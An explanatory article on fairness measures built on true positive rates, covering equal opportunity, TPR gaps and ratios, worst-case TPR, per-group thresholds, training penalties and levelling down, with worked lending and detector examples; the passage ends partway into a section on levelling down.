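# Fairness Measures Based on True Positive Rates: Equal Opportunity, Worst-Case TPR and the Standard Deviation of TPR Across Groups

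## How detectors are scored group by group

A detector flags some items and lets the rest pass. It might flag X-rays that show signs of disease, hateful posts, or pedestrians in the path of a car. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that a detector flags. Fairness measures based on the TPR compare this share across groups of people, and researchers summarise the comparison in three main ways. Equal opportunity requires every group to have the same TPR, and the usual measure of how far a detector violates it is the TPR gap, the highest group TPR minus the lowest. Worst-case TPR is the lowest TPR of any group. The standard deviation of TPR is the typical distance of the groups' TPRs from their unweighted mean.

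Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity with loans, college places and promotions in mind. The other two measures appear in work on images. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, scored a face detector by the standard deviation of its TPR across groups and found that it did notably worse on the faces of Black people. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes a training method that repeatedly looks for the subgroup whose actual positive cases get the lowest average score. That average is a proxy for the subgroup's TPR, and a low value can indicate under-diagnosis.

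*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports tests of eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets. On average, the detectors missed women about as often as men, and dark-skinned people about as often as light-skinned people. They missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 pairings of detector and dataset. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that it does not specify a measure and leaves much of the choice to the providers.

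### Four counts and the rates they give

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use a small lending example that shows where all the rates come from. A model predicts which applicants would repay a loan. There are 60 applicants in an orange group and 40 in a blue group. A real case here is a person who would repay, and the model flags the people it expects to do so. Each applicant then falls into one of four cells, and the table of the four counts is the confusion matrix. For the orange group it looks like this:

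| Orange group | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (real case) | 28 true positives | 12 false negatives | 40 |
| Would default (non-case) | 8 false positives | 12 true negatives | 20 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

The top row gives the TPR. The model finds 28 of the 40 orange applicants who would repay, so the TPR is 28/40 = 0.70. The same row also gives the false negative rate (FNR), the share of real cases that the model misses, which is 12/40 = 0.30 and always equals one minus the TPR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-cases that the model wrongly flags, 8/20 = 0.40. Precision comes from the first column and is the share of flagged people who are real cases, 28/36 = 0.78. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, (28 + 12)/60 = 0.67. The base rate is the share of the group who are real cases, 40/60, which by coincidence is also 0.67.

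The blue group has 8 true positives, 12 false negatives, 4 false positives and 16 true negatives. Putting the groups side by side:

| | Orange | Blue | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| FNR | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Base rate | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

(The prose of Garg and colleagues prints the two FPRs the wrong way round; these figures follow from their counts.)

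A blue applicant who would repay is twice as likely to be refused as an orange one, but accuracy differs less between the groups, at 0.67 against 0.60. Accuracy partly hides the gap because the model is good at spotting blue defaulters, and its 16 correct refusals in that group offset many of the 12 good borrowers it turns away.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate. If a group has base rate $p$, then

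$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{FPR}).$$

When $p$ is small, the first term hardly matters. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts no traffic death in the coming year, which is right about almost every individual but useless. With a base rate of 0.01, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.99 and a TPR of zero.

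Precision also depends on the base rate. In a group where half the people are real cases, a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 has a precision of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89. In a group where one person in a hundred is a real case, its precision is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 0.07, so more than nine in ten flags are false. The TPR has no such built-in dependence because it is calculated only from real cases. This makes it convenient for comparing groups, since base rates often differ. Grazioso and colleagues mention illnesses that are more common in one gender, for which clinicians have no reason to want demographic parity, which requires a detector to flag the same share of every group.

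### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors do not produce a yes or a no directly. They compute a score for each item, with higher scores for likelier cases, and flag the items whose score lies above a chosen threshold. Suppose a detector has scored ten posts. The five hateful ones got 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones got 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The rates then depend on where the operator puts the threshold:

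| Threshold | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Neither rate falls from one row of the table to the next. Every post that scores above 0.65 also scores above 0.45, so lowering the threshold can add flags but never remove them. Flagging more real cases raises the TPR, and flagging more non-cases raises the FPR. A single step may raise only one of the rates, as the step from 0.65 to 0.45 does here, but both rise over any long series of steps.

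Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along this curve, so the developer needs better scores to raise the TPR above the curve at a given FPR. The curve is often summarized by the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. In the example above, the hateful post scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of a hateful and a harmless post, so the AUC is 0.84, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

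The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and the score is the true probability of being a real case, then a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors. If false alarms are worse, the threshold should be higher.

An audit of commercial moderation services shows how much this choice can matter. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services on datasets including ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of veiled hate speech. On ToxiGen, Google's text moderation service and Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had almost the same accuracy, 62.7% and 61.6%. Google's service missed 35.5% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones, while Perspective missed 75.4% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. But Perspective had a much higher AUC, 82.9% against 65.0%.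 Its scores separated hateful from harmless texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Customers generally choose the threshold themselves.

Comparing TPR between groups also requires a threshold, because TPR is defined only at a given threshold. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) sets each model's threshold so that the FPR over all patients is 0.20, then measures each subgroup's TPR and FPR at that threshold. Each subgroup has its own ROC curve, and a shared threshold may correspond to quite different points on those curves.

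### Whose positives, and whose groups

The word "positive" means only that the answer to the detector's question is yes. In lending, a positive prediction brings a benefit, and Hardt and colleagues had such cases in mind when they called the positive outcome "advantaged". In medicine, a positive may be a tumour, and a patient who has one wants the detector to find it. Garg and colleagues add the example of a parolee who commits a new crime, where a positive prediction may well harm the person. TPR is calculated the same way in all of these cases, but a high TPR has different consequences for the people in the group.

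The groups also need to be defined carefully. A lender's groups consist of the people it judges, while a pedestrian detector's groups consist of the people it is supposed to protect. *RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025), for example, compares TPRs across groups of the people a self-driving car has to detect. Posts in a hate speech audit can be grouped either way. If an auditor groups them by whom they attack, the TPR for women is the share of hateful posts about women that the detector flags. Grouping the same posts by who wrote them, for instance to see whether the detector treats African-American English differently, gives a different set of rates. Hartmann and colleagues discuss harm to both targets, who can be left without protection, and speakers, who can be silenced by false alarms. A table of group TPRs for a moderation system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether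 the groups are made up of targets or authors.

### Four detectors and an average that hides a group

Four imaginary detectors show how the three measures differ. Suppose we test each one on the same four groups, which contain 400, 300, 200 and 100 real cases, for a total of 1,000.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | FPR in every group | Overall TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.835 |
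| Detector 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Detector 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Detector 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Detector 4, the bottom row of the threshold table, flags everyone. It finds every real case but is useless because its flags don't distinguish real cases from the rest.

The overall TPR is an average of the group TPRs in which each group counts according to its share $w_g$ of all real cases:

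$$\text{overall TPR} = \sum_g w_g \times \text{TPR}_g.$$

Detector 3 finds 380 + 285 + 190 + 65 = 920 of the 1,000 real cases, which gives it a high overall TPR of 0.92, but it misses 35 of the 100 real cases in the fourth group. If it missed all 100, its overall TPR would fall only to 0.855, which is still higher than Detector 1's.

A group counts for less in this average if it is small or has a low base rate. Two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 0.10 and 0.02 contribute 100 and 20 real cases, so the first counts five times as much as the second. Unbalanced test data can skew the average further. About 71% of the images that Moussi and colleagues annotated show White people, so an overall TPR on such data is mostly a TPR for White faces. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) raises the same problem in pedestrian detection, where developers who work to lower the overall miss rate (the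 FNR over all pedestrians) can leave large differences between subgroups.

Current language models show the problem too. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them on HateCheck, a public test suite in which 421 sentence templates are repeated for seven groups, with only the group's name changed. All four models scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of non-hateful sentences correctly let through. DeepSeek Flash scored highest, at 0.966, but missed hateful statements about women 4.4 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups. For Hy4 Preview, which scored 0.959, the difference was 8.3 points. Because the sentences were otherwise identical, harder examples in the women's set cannot explain these differences.

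The remedy is to compute the TPR separately for each group and compare the results, which is easy with two or three groups. With dozens of groups, or many versions of a detector to compare, people want a single number, which always leaves something out. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a hiring model on made-up data and gets FNRs that correspond to TPRs of 0.81 for men, 0.74 for women and 0.64 for non-binary applicants. The gap between the highest and lowest TPR is 0.17. That figure alone doesn't show which group has the lowest TPR, or whether the rates run from 0.64 to 0.81 or from 0.10 to 0.27.

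## Equal opportunity as equal true positive rates

### The definition beside two others

Hardt and colleagues write $Y = 1$ for a real case, $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a flag and $A$ for a person's group. A detector satisfies equal opportunity for two groups $a$ and $b$ if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = a) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = b).$$

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be equal across all groups, so an actual positive case has the same chance of being flagged whichever group it belongs to.

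Demographic parity drops the condition $Y = 1$ and compares the share of all people that the detector flags, $\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a)$. Equalized odds keeps the condition and adds the same equality for non-cases, $Y = 0$, so the FPRs have to match as well. The lending model from the previous section violates all three requirements:

| Rate | Which requirement compares it | Orange | Blue | Orange, perfect model | Blue, perfect model |
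|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | Demographic parity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| TPR | Equal opportunity, equalized odds | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FPR | Equalized odds | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns describe a model that never errs. It approves only the applicants who would repay, 40 of the 60 orange and 20 of the 40 blue, and so violates demographic parity. To satisfy demographic parity, the lender would have to reject orange applicants who would repay or lend to blue applicants who would default. A perfect model always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for preferring these two criteria, and add that both become easier to satisfy as predictions improve.

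Demographic parity can also hold when the lender assesses one group carelessly. Suppose the lender approves 60% of each group but picks carefully among orange applicants and at random among blue ones. The TPR is then 0.60 for blue applicants but could be as high as 0.90 for orange applicants. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill will, because the lender has little data on one group.

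Pushing a model towards demographic parity can reverse which group has the higher TPR. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports experiments on models trained to withstand deliberately altered inputs. When the limit on demographic parity was tightened from 0.025 to 0.005, the TPR difference in one logistic regression model went from 9.8 percentage points in favour of one group to 19.9 points in favour of the other. The average difference changed direction in all eight combinations of model and attack.

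The choice between equal opportunity and equalized odds depends on how much false positives matter. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, suggests equal opportunity where the historical data are useful and a false positive is much less likely to cause harm than a false negative. It suggests equalized odds where false positives and false negatives matter about equally.

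### Finding a threshold for each group

If a detector produces scores, its developer can equalize the TPRs without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues describe a way to do this that minimizes the expected loss from errors. In an imaginary example, groups A and B each have 100 real cases and 100 non-cases, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

The developer first draws a separate ROC curve for each group, then picks a target TPR, say 0.6. On a plot with the TPR on the vertical axis, this target is a horizontal line that crosses both curves. Each crossing point corresponds to a threshold for that group and an FPR that comes with it. The developer adds up the cost of the errors in both groups and repeats the exercise for other targets:

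| Target TPR | Threshold for A | FPR in A | Threshold for B | FPR in B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 42 | 53 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 35 | 51 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 30 | 53 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 37 | 63 | 100 |

A shared TPR of 0.8 gives the fewest errors under equal opportunity. Without the fairness requirement, the developer would use a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, which gives 81 errors and TPRs of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. To meet the requirement, the developer keeps the threshold for A at 0.50 and lowers the one for B to 0.40. The detector then finds ten more real cases in B but raises twelve more false alarms, so the total rises by two errors to 83.

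The total cost is a convex function of the target TPR, so it falls to a minimum and then rises again, as in the last column. A ternary search can therefore find the minimum without trying every target. It computes the cost at two targets, one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the target with the higher cost, and repeats. Each round shrinks the range by a third.

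Equalized odds is harder to reach because both groups must have the same TPR and the same FPR. In the example, A's curve lies above B's everywhere except at the two ends, so no pair of thresholds gives matching rates unless the operator flags everyone or no one. B can't match A's TPR of 0.80 at an FPR of 0.10, so A's rates have to get worse. The best common point is B's best point, a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.21. No single threshold puts A there, since the threshold that gives A a TPR of 0.70 has an FPR of only 0.05. But the operator can get there by giving each person in A who scores above 0.20 a 7/9 chance of being flagged. This gives a TPR of 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.70 and an FPR of 0.27 × 7/9 = 0.21. The total is now 102 errors, and the operator is deliberately discarding information about people in group A.

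If the groups' ROC curves cross at a good point, equalized odds needs no such randomization. Equal opportunity never needs it when the curves are continuous, because a horizontal line at the target TPR crosses each of them. But if the detector gives only a yes or a no, the operator has no threshold to adjust. The operator could still raise B's TPR from 0.70 to 0.80 by flagging a third of B's unflagged members at random, but B's FPR would rise from 0.21 to about 0.47, compared with 0.33 if the operator could lower a threshold instead.

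The twelve extra false alarms illustrate Hardt and colleagues' other main argument. When a detector predicts poorly for a group and everyone faces the same threshold, the group's members are harmed because more of their cases are missed. Equal opportunity shifts the burden to the decision maker, who has to flag more people in that group and absorb the extra mistakes. A lender would lose money on defaults, which gives it a reason to collect better data about the group. Equalized odds strengthens this incentive, since poor predictions for even a small group force the decision maker to accept equally poor performance for every other group.

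This argument works best in lending, where the lender loses money on false positives. If the detector selects people for a police search or removes posts, much of the harm from a false positive falls on the person wrongly flagged, who may well belong to the group the requirement was supposed to help.

Adjusting thresholds afterwards also has a theoretical justification. If the score is the best possible estimate of each person's probability of being a real case, Hardt and colleagues prove that some rule using only the score and the group is optimal among all rules that satisfy equal opportunity. If the score is close to the best estimate, the adjusted rule is close to optimal. But they warn that the result can still be a poor detector and recommend using better features and more data first where these are available.

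### Penalties during training

With separate thresholds, the operator must know each person's group when making a decision, and two people with the same score can get different decisions. Developers who can't or don't want to use separate thresholds can instead add a penalty for unequal TPRs to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, give the form of the best possible classifier under such a penalty, building on earlier work. Let $\alpha$ be the threshold that the costs of errors alone would call for, $\pi$ the overall base rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If the classifier may use group membership and the penalty isn't too strong, it should flag people whose probability of being a real case exceeds

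$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - \lambda(1-\bar{\alpha})/\pi} \;\text{ in the better-served group,} \qquad \frac{\alpha}{1 + \lambda\bar{\alpha}/\pi} \;\text{ in the other,}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is a constant between 0 and 1 whose value depends on whether the penalty concerns the difference between the TPRs or their ratio. With $\alpha = \pi = \bar{\alpha} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the thresholds are 0.56 and 0.45. The penalty therefore leads back to one threshold per group. If the classifier may not use group membership, the threshold depends on how likely a real case with the same features is to belong to each group.

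In practice, training can't work with the TPR directly. A flag switches abruptly from no to yes at the threshold, while the usual training algorithms need a quantity that changes smoothly. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, use the loss itself as a stand-in. For a real case with score $p$, the standard cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, so a group whose real cases get low scores has a high average loss. Their method minimises

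$$L + \lambda \sum_{y} \sum_{a} \left| L_{y,a} - L_{y} \right|,$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all examples, $L_y$ the average over examples of class $y$, and $L_{y,a}$ the average over those that also belong to group $a$. With two groups, this amounts to giving more weight to examples from whichever group currently has the higher loss within each class, and less weight to the other group's.

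Shen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with writers of African-American English and writers of Standard American English as the groups. The second was to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from a short biography, with men and women as the groups. They compared the method with reweighting the data so that every combination of group and class counts equally, and with FairBatch, which changes how often it draws examples from each group during training.

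| Training method | Tweets: accuracy (%) | Tweets: TPR gap (points) | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Biographies: TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| Reweighted data | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 8.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.8 | 15.4 | 81.8 | 10.8 |
| Loss-difference penalty | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |

The tweets are an easy case for such methods. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African-American English were happy and 80% of the others were sad, so a model could do well by guessing the mood from the dialect. The test data lacked this pattern. This probably explains why accuracy rose as the gap shrank, and why simple reweighting achieved most of the reduction. On the biographies, FairBatch did better than the penalty on both accuracy and the gap.

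One variant of the penalty only raised the weight of the worse-served group. On the biographies, it cut the gap to 9.0 points with 80.0% accuracy. Another variant only lowered the weight of the better-served group, and both its gap and its accuracy were worse than with ordinary training.

The average loss is an imperfect stand-in for the TPR. Suppose every real case in one group scores 0.6, while in another group half score 0.9 and half score 0.4. The average loss is the same in both groups, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6 and the penalty for real cases is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first group has a TPR of 1 and the second has a TPR of 0.5.

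Song and colleagues studied when minimising a smooth stand-in for the original objective yields the classifier that is best under the original. For two groups, they derived conditions on the slopes of the loss functions at the decision boundary. These conditions also depend on how the accuracy loss and the fairness loss interact, so choosing a suitable loss for each separately isn't enough. They also proved that, when the conditions hold, driving the smooth objective towards its minimum drives the original objective towards its own. Both results concern averages over the whole population, not over a limited training sample.

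Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a more direct penalty in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*. They predicted which of 67,901 high-risk American patients would progress to end-stage kidney disease within a year; 2,817 did. They chose equal opportunity because they judged missing a patient, who then loses the chance of more intensive treatment, to be much worse than a false alarm. Race and ethnicity defined the groups, but the model didn't use them as predictors.

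For each group $g$, they added to the loss the penalty

$$\lambda_g n_g \left( \bar{p}_{\text{ref}} - \bar{p}_g \right),$$

where $n_g$ is the size of the group, $\bar{p}_g$ the average score of its real cases, and $\bar{p}_{\text{ref}}$ the average score of real cases in a reference group, here White patients. Average scores aren't TPRs either. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the second group has the higher average score, 0.65 against 0.60, and the lower TPR.

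This penalty also keeps falling after the groups are equal. With a large enough $\lambda_g$, training would give every patient in group $g$ a score of 1 and every reference patient a score of 0. Nakamoto and colleagues therefore tried many random combinations of penalty strengths and chose among them using actual TPRs, counting only how far each group fell below the reference group. The best-balanced model kept the original accuracy of 0.95, raised the overall TPR from 0.38 to 0.39, and eliminated the shortfall for Black and Hispanic non-white patients. Asian patients, about 2% of the sample, still had a TPR 0.10 below that of White patients, compared with 0.15 before.

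In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) build fairness in earlier, when the model is first trained. A tabular foundation model is a network that its makers train once on many tables. It then makes predictions about a new table from labelled examples in its input, without further training, so a user cannot add a fairness penalty. Kenfack and colleagues trained such a network on 300,000 artificial tables and treated a random column of each as the group. A second output predicted the group, and training altered the rest of the network to make that prediction harder.

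On 120 tasks from US census surveys, the TPR gap averaged 0.098 for TabPFNv2.5, a leading model trained without a fairness measure. It averaged 0.065 for a much simpler network trained with a mild version of the measure and 0.025 with a strong version. Accuracy was 0.770 for TabPFNv2.5, 0.729 for the network with the mild version and 0.688 with the strong version. The network's simplicity probably explains some of the difference in accuracy. On ten of the tasks, the same network trained without the measure was about as accurate as with the mild version.

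### From an equality to a number

A real detector's TPR is almost never exactly equal across groups, so researchers usually report the TPR gap, the largest difference in TPR between any two groups. For equalized odds, Fairlearn calculates one gap for the TPR and one for the FPR and reports the larger.

Some researchers instead divide the lowest TPR by the highest, so that 1 means equality. TPRs of 0.10 and 0.20 have the same difference as TPRs of 0.80 and 0.90, but the ratios are 0.50 and 0.89. The same difference therefore looks more serious as a ratio when all the TPRs are low. The ratio also changes if researchers compare false negative rates (FNRs) instead of TPRs. TPRs of 0.80 and 0.90 correspond to FNRs of 0.20 and 0.10, whose ratio is 0.50, while the difference remains 0.10.

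*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* measures unfairness as one minus the average of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio. On 3,300 eye scans, its training method reduced this figure from 0.354 to 0.226, compared with 0.330 for FairBatch. Small FPRs can dominate this measure. For example, two groups with equal TPRs but FPRs of 0.01 and 0.02 score 0.25.

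Using ratios can also lead to misuse of the "four-fifths rule", which counts a ratio of at least 0.8 as fair. The rule comes from US federal employment law, where a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is only preliminary evidence of discrimination. According to Fairlearn, the rule is not valid outside that setting.

Nakamoto and colleagues measure each group against the reference group and then combine the differences in one of three ways: an average weighted by group size, an average that counts every group equally, or the maximum. Applied to their own results, these give quite different pictures:

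| | Black | Hispanic non-white | Asian | Average weighted by size | Equal-weight average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR shortfall without penalty | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| TPR shortfall with penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The penalty removed about 85% of the unfairness as measured by the first average, but a third as measured by the maximum. The choice of measure also affects which model the developer selects. Some of the models that Nakamoto and colleagues selected by the maximum reduced the shortfall for Asian patients to between 0.02 and 0.04, but the overall TPR fell to between 0.27 and 0.32.

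A detector with more than two classes has no single positive class, so Shen and colleagues calculate a TPR gap for every class and take the root mean square (the square root of the average squared gap). The biography gaps in the table above were calculated this way. If one of 28 occupations had a gap of 0.50 and the others had none, the root mean square would be only 0.09.

Grazioso and colleagues instead report the largest gap over all classes and all pairs of groups. They consider equal opportunity impossible to generalise and replace it with two requirements. Diagonal Equality requires each class to have the same TPR in every group. With only two classes, this is equivalent to equalized odds because it covers non-cases as well as real cases. Off-diagonal Equality requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in every group. Suppose a triage system correctly classifies 80% of urgent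 patients in each of two groups, but sends the rest to the "soon" queue in one group and home in the other. The system satisfies Diagonal Equality for urgent patients but not Off-diagonal Equality.

A common shortcut is to pick one class, merge all the others and use the ordinary two-class measures. Grazioso and colleagues found that this usually understates the disparity. They predicted whether students would drop out, remain enrolled or graduate, with groups defined by gender and by whether the student was international. The largest violation of equalized odds was 0.61 over the three outcomes, but between 0.40 and 0.45 when they merged two of the outcomes in the same predictions.

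### The four detectors by their gap

The four imaginary detectors from the previous section score as follows. The last two columns use group 1 as the reference group.

| | Group TPRs | TPR gap | Lowest/highest TPR | Equal-weight average shortfall | Maximum shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Detector 2 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
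| Detector 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Detector 4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Detectors 2 and 4 satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, but Detector 2 misses 40% of real cases in every group and Detector 4 flags everyone. Detector 3 has a gap of 0.30, even though it finds more real cases than Detector 2 in all four groups at the same FPR. Replacing it with Detector 2 would close the gap only by levelling down, since the TPR would fall in every group. Detectors 1 and 3 have the same gap, although Detector 3 is better for every group.

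The kidney study had a similar result. Nakamoto and colleagues compared their models with an existing method that limits how far the TPRs may differ. In one setting, this method left no group with a shortfall and had the highest accuracy of any model, 0.96. But its overall TPR was 0.14, so it missed about six in seven of the patients who later developed end-stage disease.

The TPR gap also doesn't measure false alarms. In the worked example with groups A and B, both groups have a TPR of 0.80 under equal opportunity, but the FPR is 0.10 in A and 0.33 in B, so a non-case in B is more than three times as likely to be flagged. Detector 4, the extreme case, has an FPR of 1.0 in every group, so checking for equalized odds wouldn't expose it.

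Finally, the gap doesn't show which group has the lower TPR. If groups 1 and 4 exchanged TPRs in Detector 1, the gap would still be 0.30, even though group 1 has 400 of the 1,000 real cases and group 4 has only 100. Signed differences show which group is worse off, but they can cancel out when averaged. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, the logistic model's TPR difference at one setting averaged −2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points across training runs. Some runs favoured one group and some the other, so the small average didn't mean that any particular model treated the groups equally.

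## Worst-case true positive rate and levelling down

The TPR gap puts Detector 2 ahead of Detector 3, even though Detector 3 finds more real cases in every group. Worst-case TPR avoids this mistake because it depends on how well the worst-served group does, whatever the distance to the others:

$$\text{worst-case TPR} = \min_g \text{TPR}_g.$$

A developer who adopts this measure looks for the detector with the highest minimum TPR across groups, which is also the one with the lowest maximum FNR. Researchers therefore call the aim minimax fairness. Nobody knows in practice how high the minimum TPR could go, so Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) use a relative version in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, in which one model is fairer than another if its worst-served group has a lower error.

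The four imaginary detectors now compare as follows:

| | Group TPRs | TPR gap | Worst-case TPR | Lowest of all TPRs and (1 − FPR)s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detector 2 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detector 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Detector 4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Detector 3 beats Detector 2 despite its larger gap. But Detector 4 beats them both by flagging everyone.

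### Limiting false alarms

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out this weakness and report the accuracy of the worst-served group instead. Accuracy is a poor measure when positive cases are rare, because a detector that never flags anyone is then highly accurate in every group.

A better fix is to split each group by the true answer. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, did this with intensive care patients, treating those who died and those who survived as separate groups. Accuracy among a group's real cases is its TPR, and accuracy among its non-cases is one minus its FPR, so the lowest accuracy covers both kinds of error. The last column of the table shows this lowest accuracy, which falls to zero for Detector 4.

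The operator can also cap the number of flags or false alarms. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) mentions a health authority that can afford to screen only a fixed share of the population and wants the highest recall (TPR) within that limit.

It matters whether the FPR cap applies to each group or to everyone together. Take groups A and B from the previous section, with 100 real cases and 100 non-cases each. If the FPR may not exceed 0.33 in either group, B's TPR can be at most 0.80, while A's can be 0.90 at an FPR of 0.27. Equal opportunity would then require the operator to lower A's TPR to 0.80, which would spare 17 people in A a false alarm but find no additional cases in B.

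Now suppose the cap is 43 false alarms in total. If A keeps its TPR of 0.90, it uses 27 of them, and the remaining 16 give B a TPR between 0.60 and 0.70. Lowering A's TPR to 0.80 frees enough false alarms to raise B's to 0.80. Here, maximizing the minimum TPR and requiring equal opportunity give the same pair of thresholds, and A's loss makes B's gain possible.

### Ignoring every group but one

Detectors 1 and 2 both have a worst-case TPR of 0.60, although Detector 1 finds 235 more of the 1,000 real cases at the same FPR. Worse, a tiny gain for the lowest group outweighs any loss to the others. For example, a detector with a TPR of 0.66 in every group would rank above Detector 3, even though it would find only one more real case in group 4 and 261 fewer in the other three groups.

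Martinez and colleagues break the tie by requiring Pareto efficiency, which means they reject a model if another is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. This rules out Detector 2 in favour of Detector 1. It doesn't rule out the detector with a TPR of 0.66 for every group, because group 4 has a slightly higher TPR with it than with Detector 3.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, offer a relaxed version that deals with the second problem. The developer lets the error in the worst-served group rise somewhat above the lowest achievable level and maximises overall accuracy within that tolerance, which someone still has to choose. If the developer accepted any minimum TPR of at least 0.65, for instance, Detector 3 would be allowed again.

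### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making better-served groups worse off without helping the others. Philosophers have long used it as an objection to theories that value equality for its own sake, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common fairness methods do it routinely.

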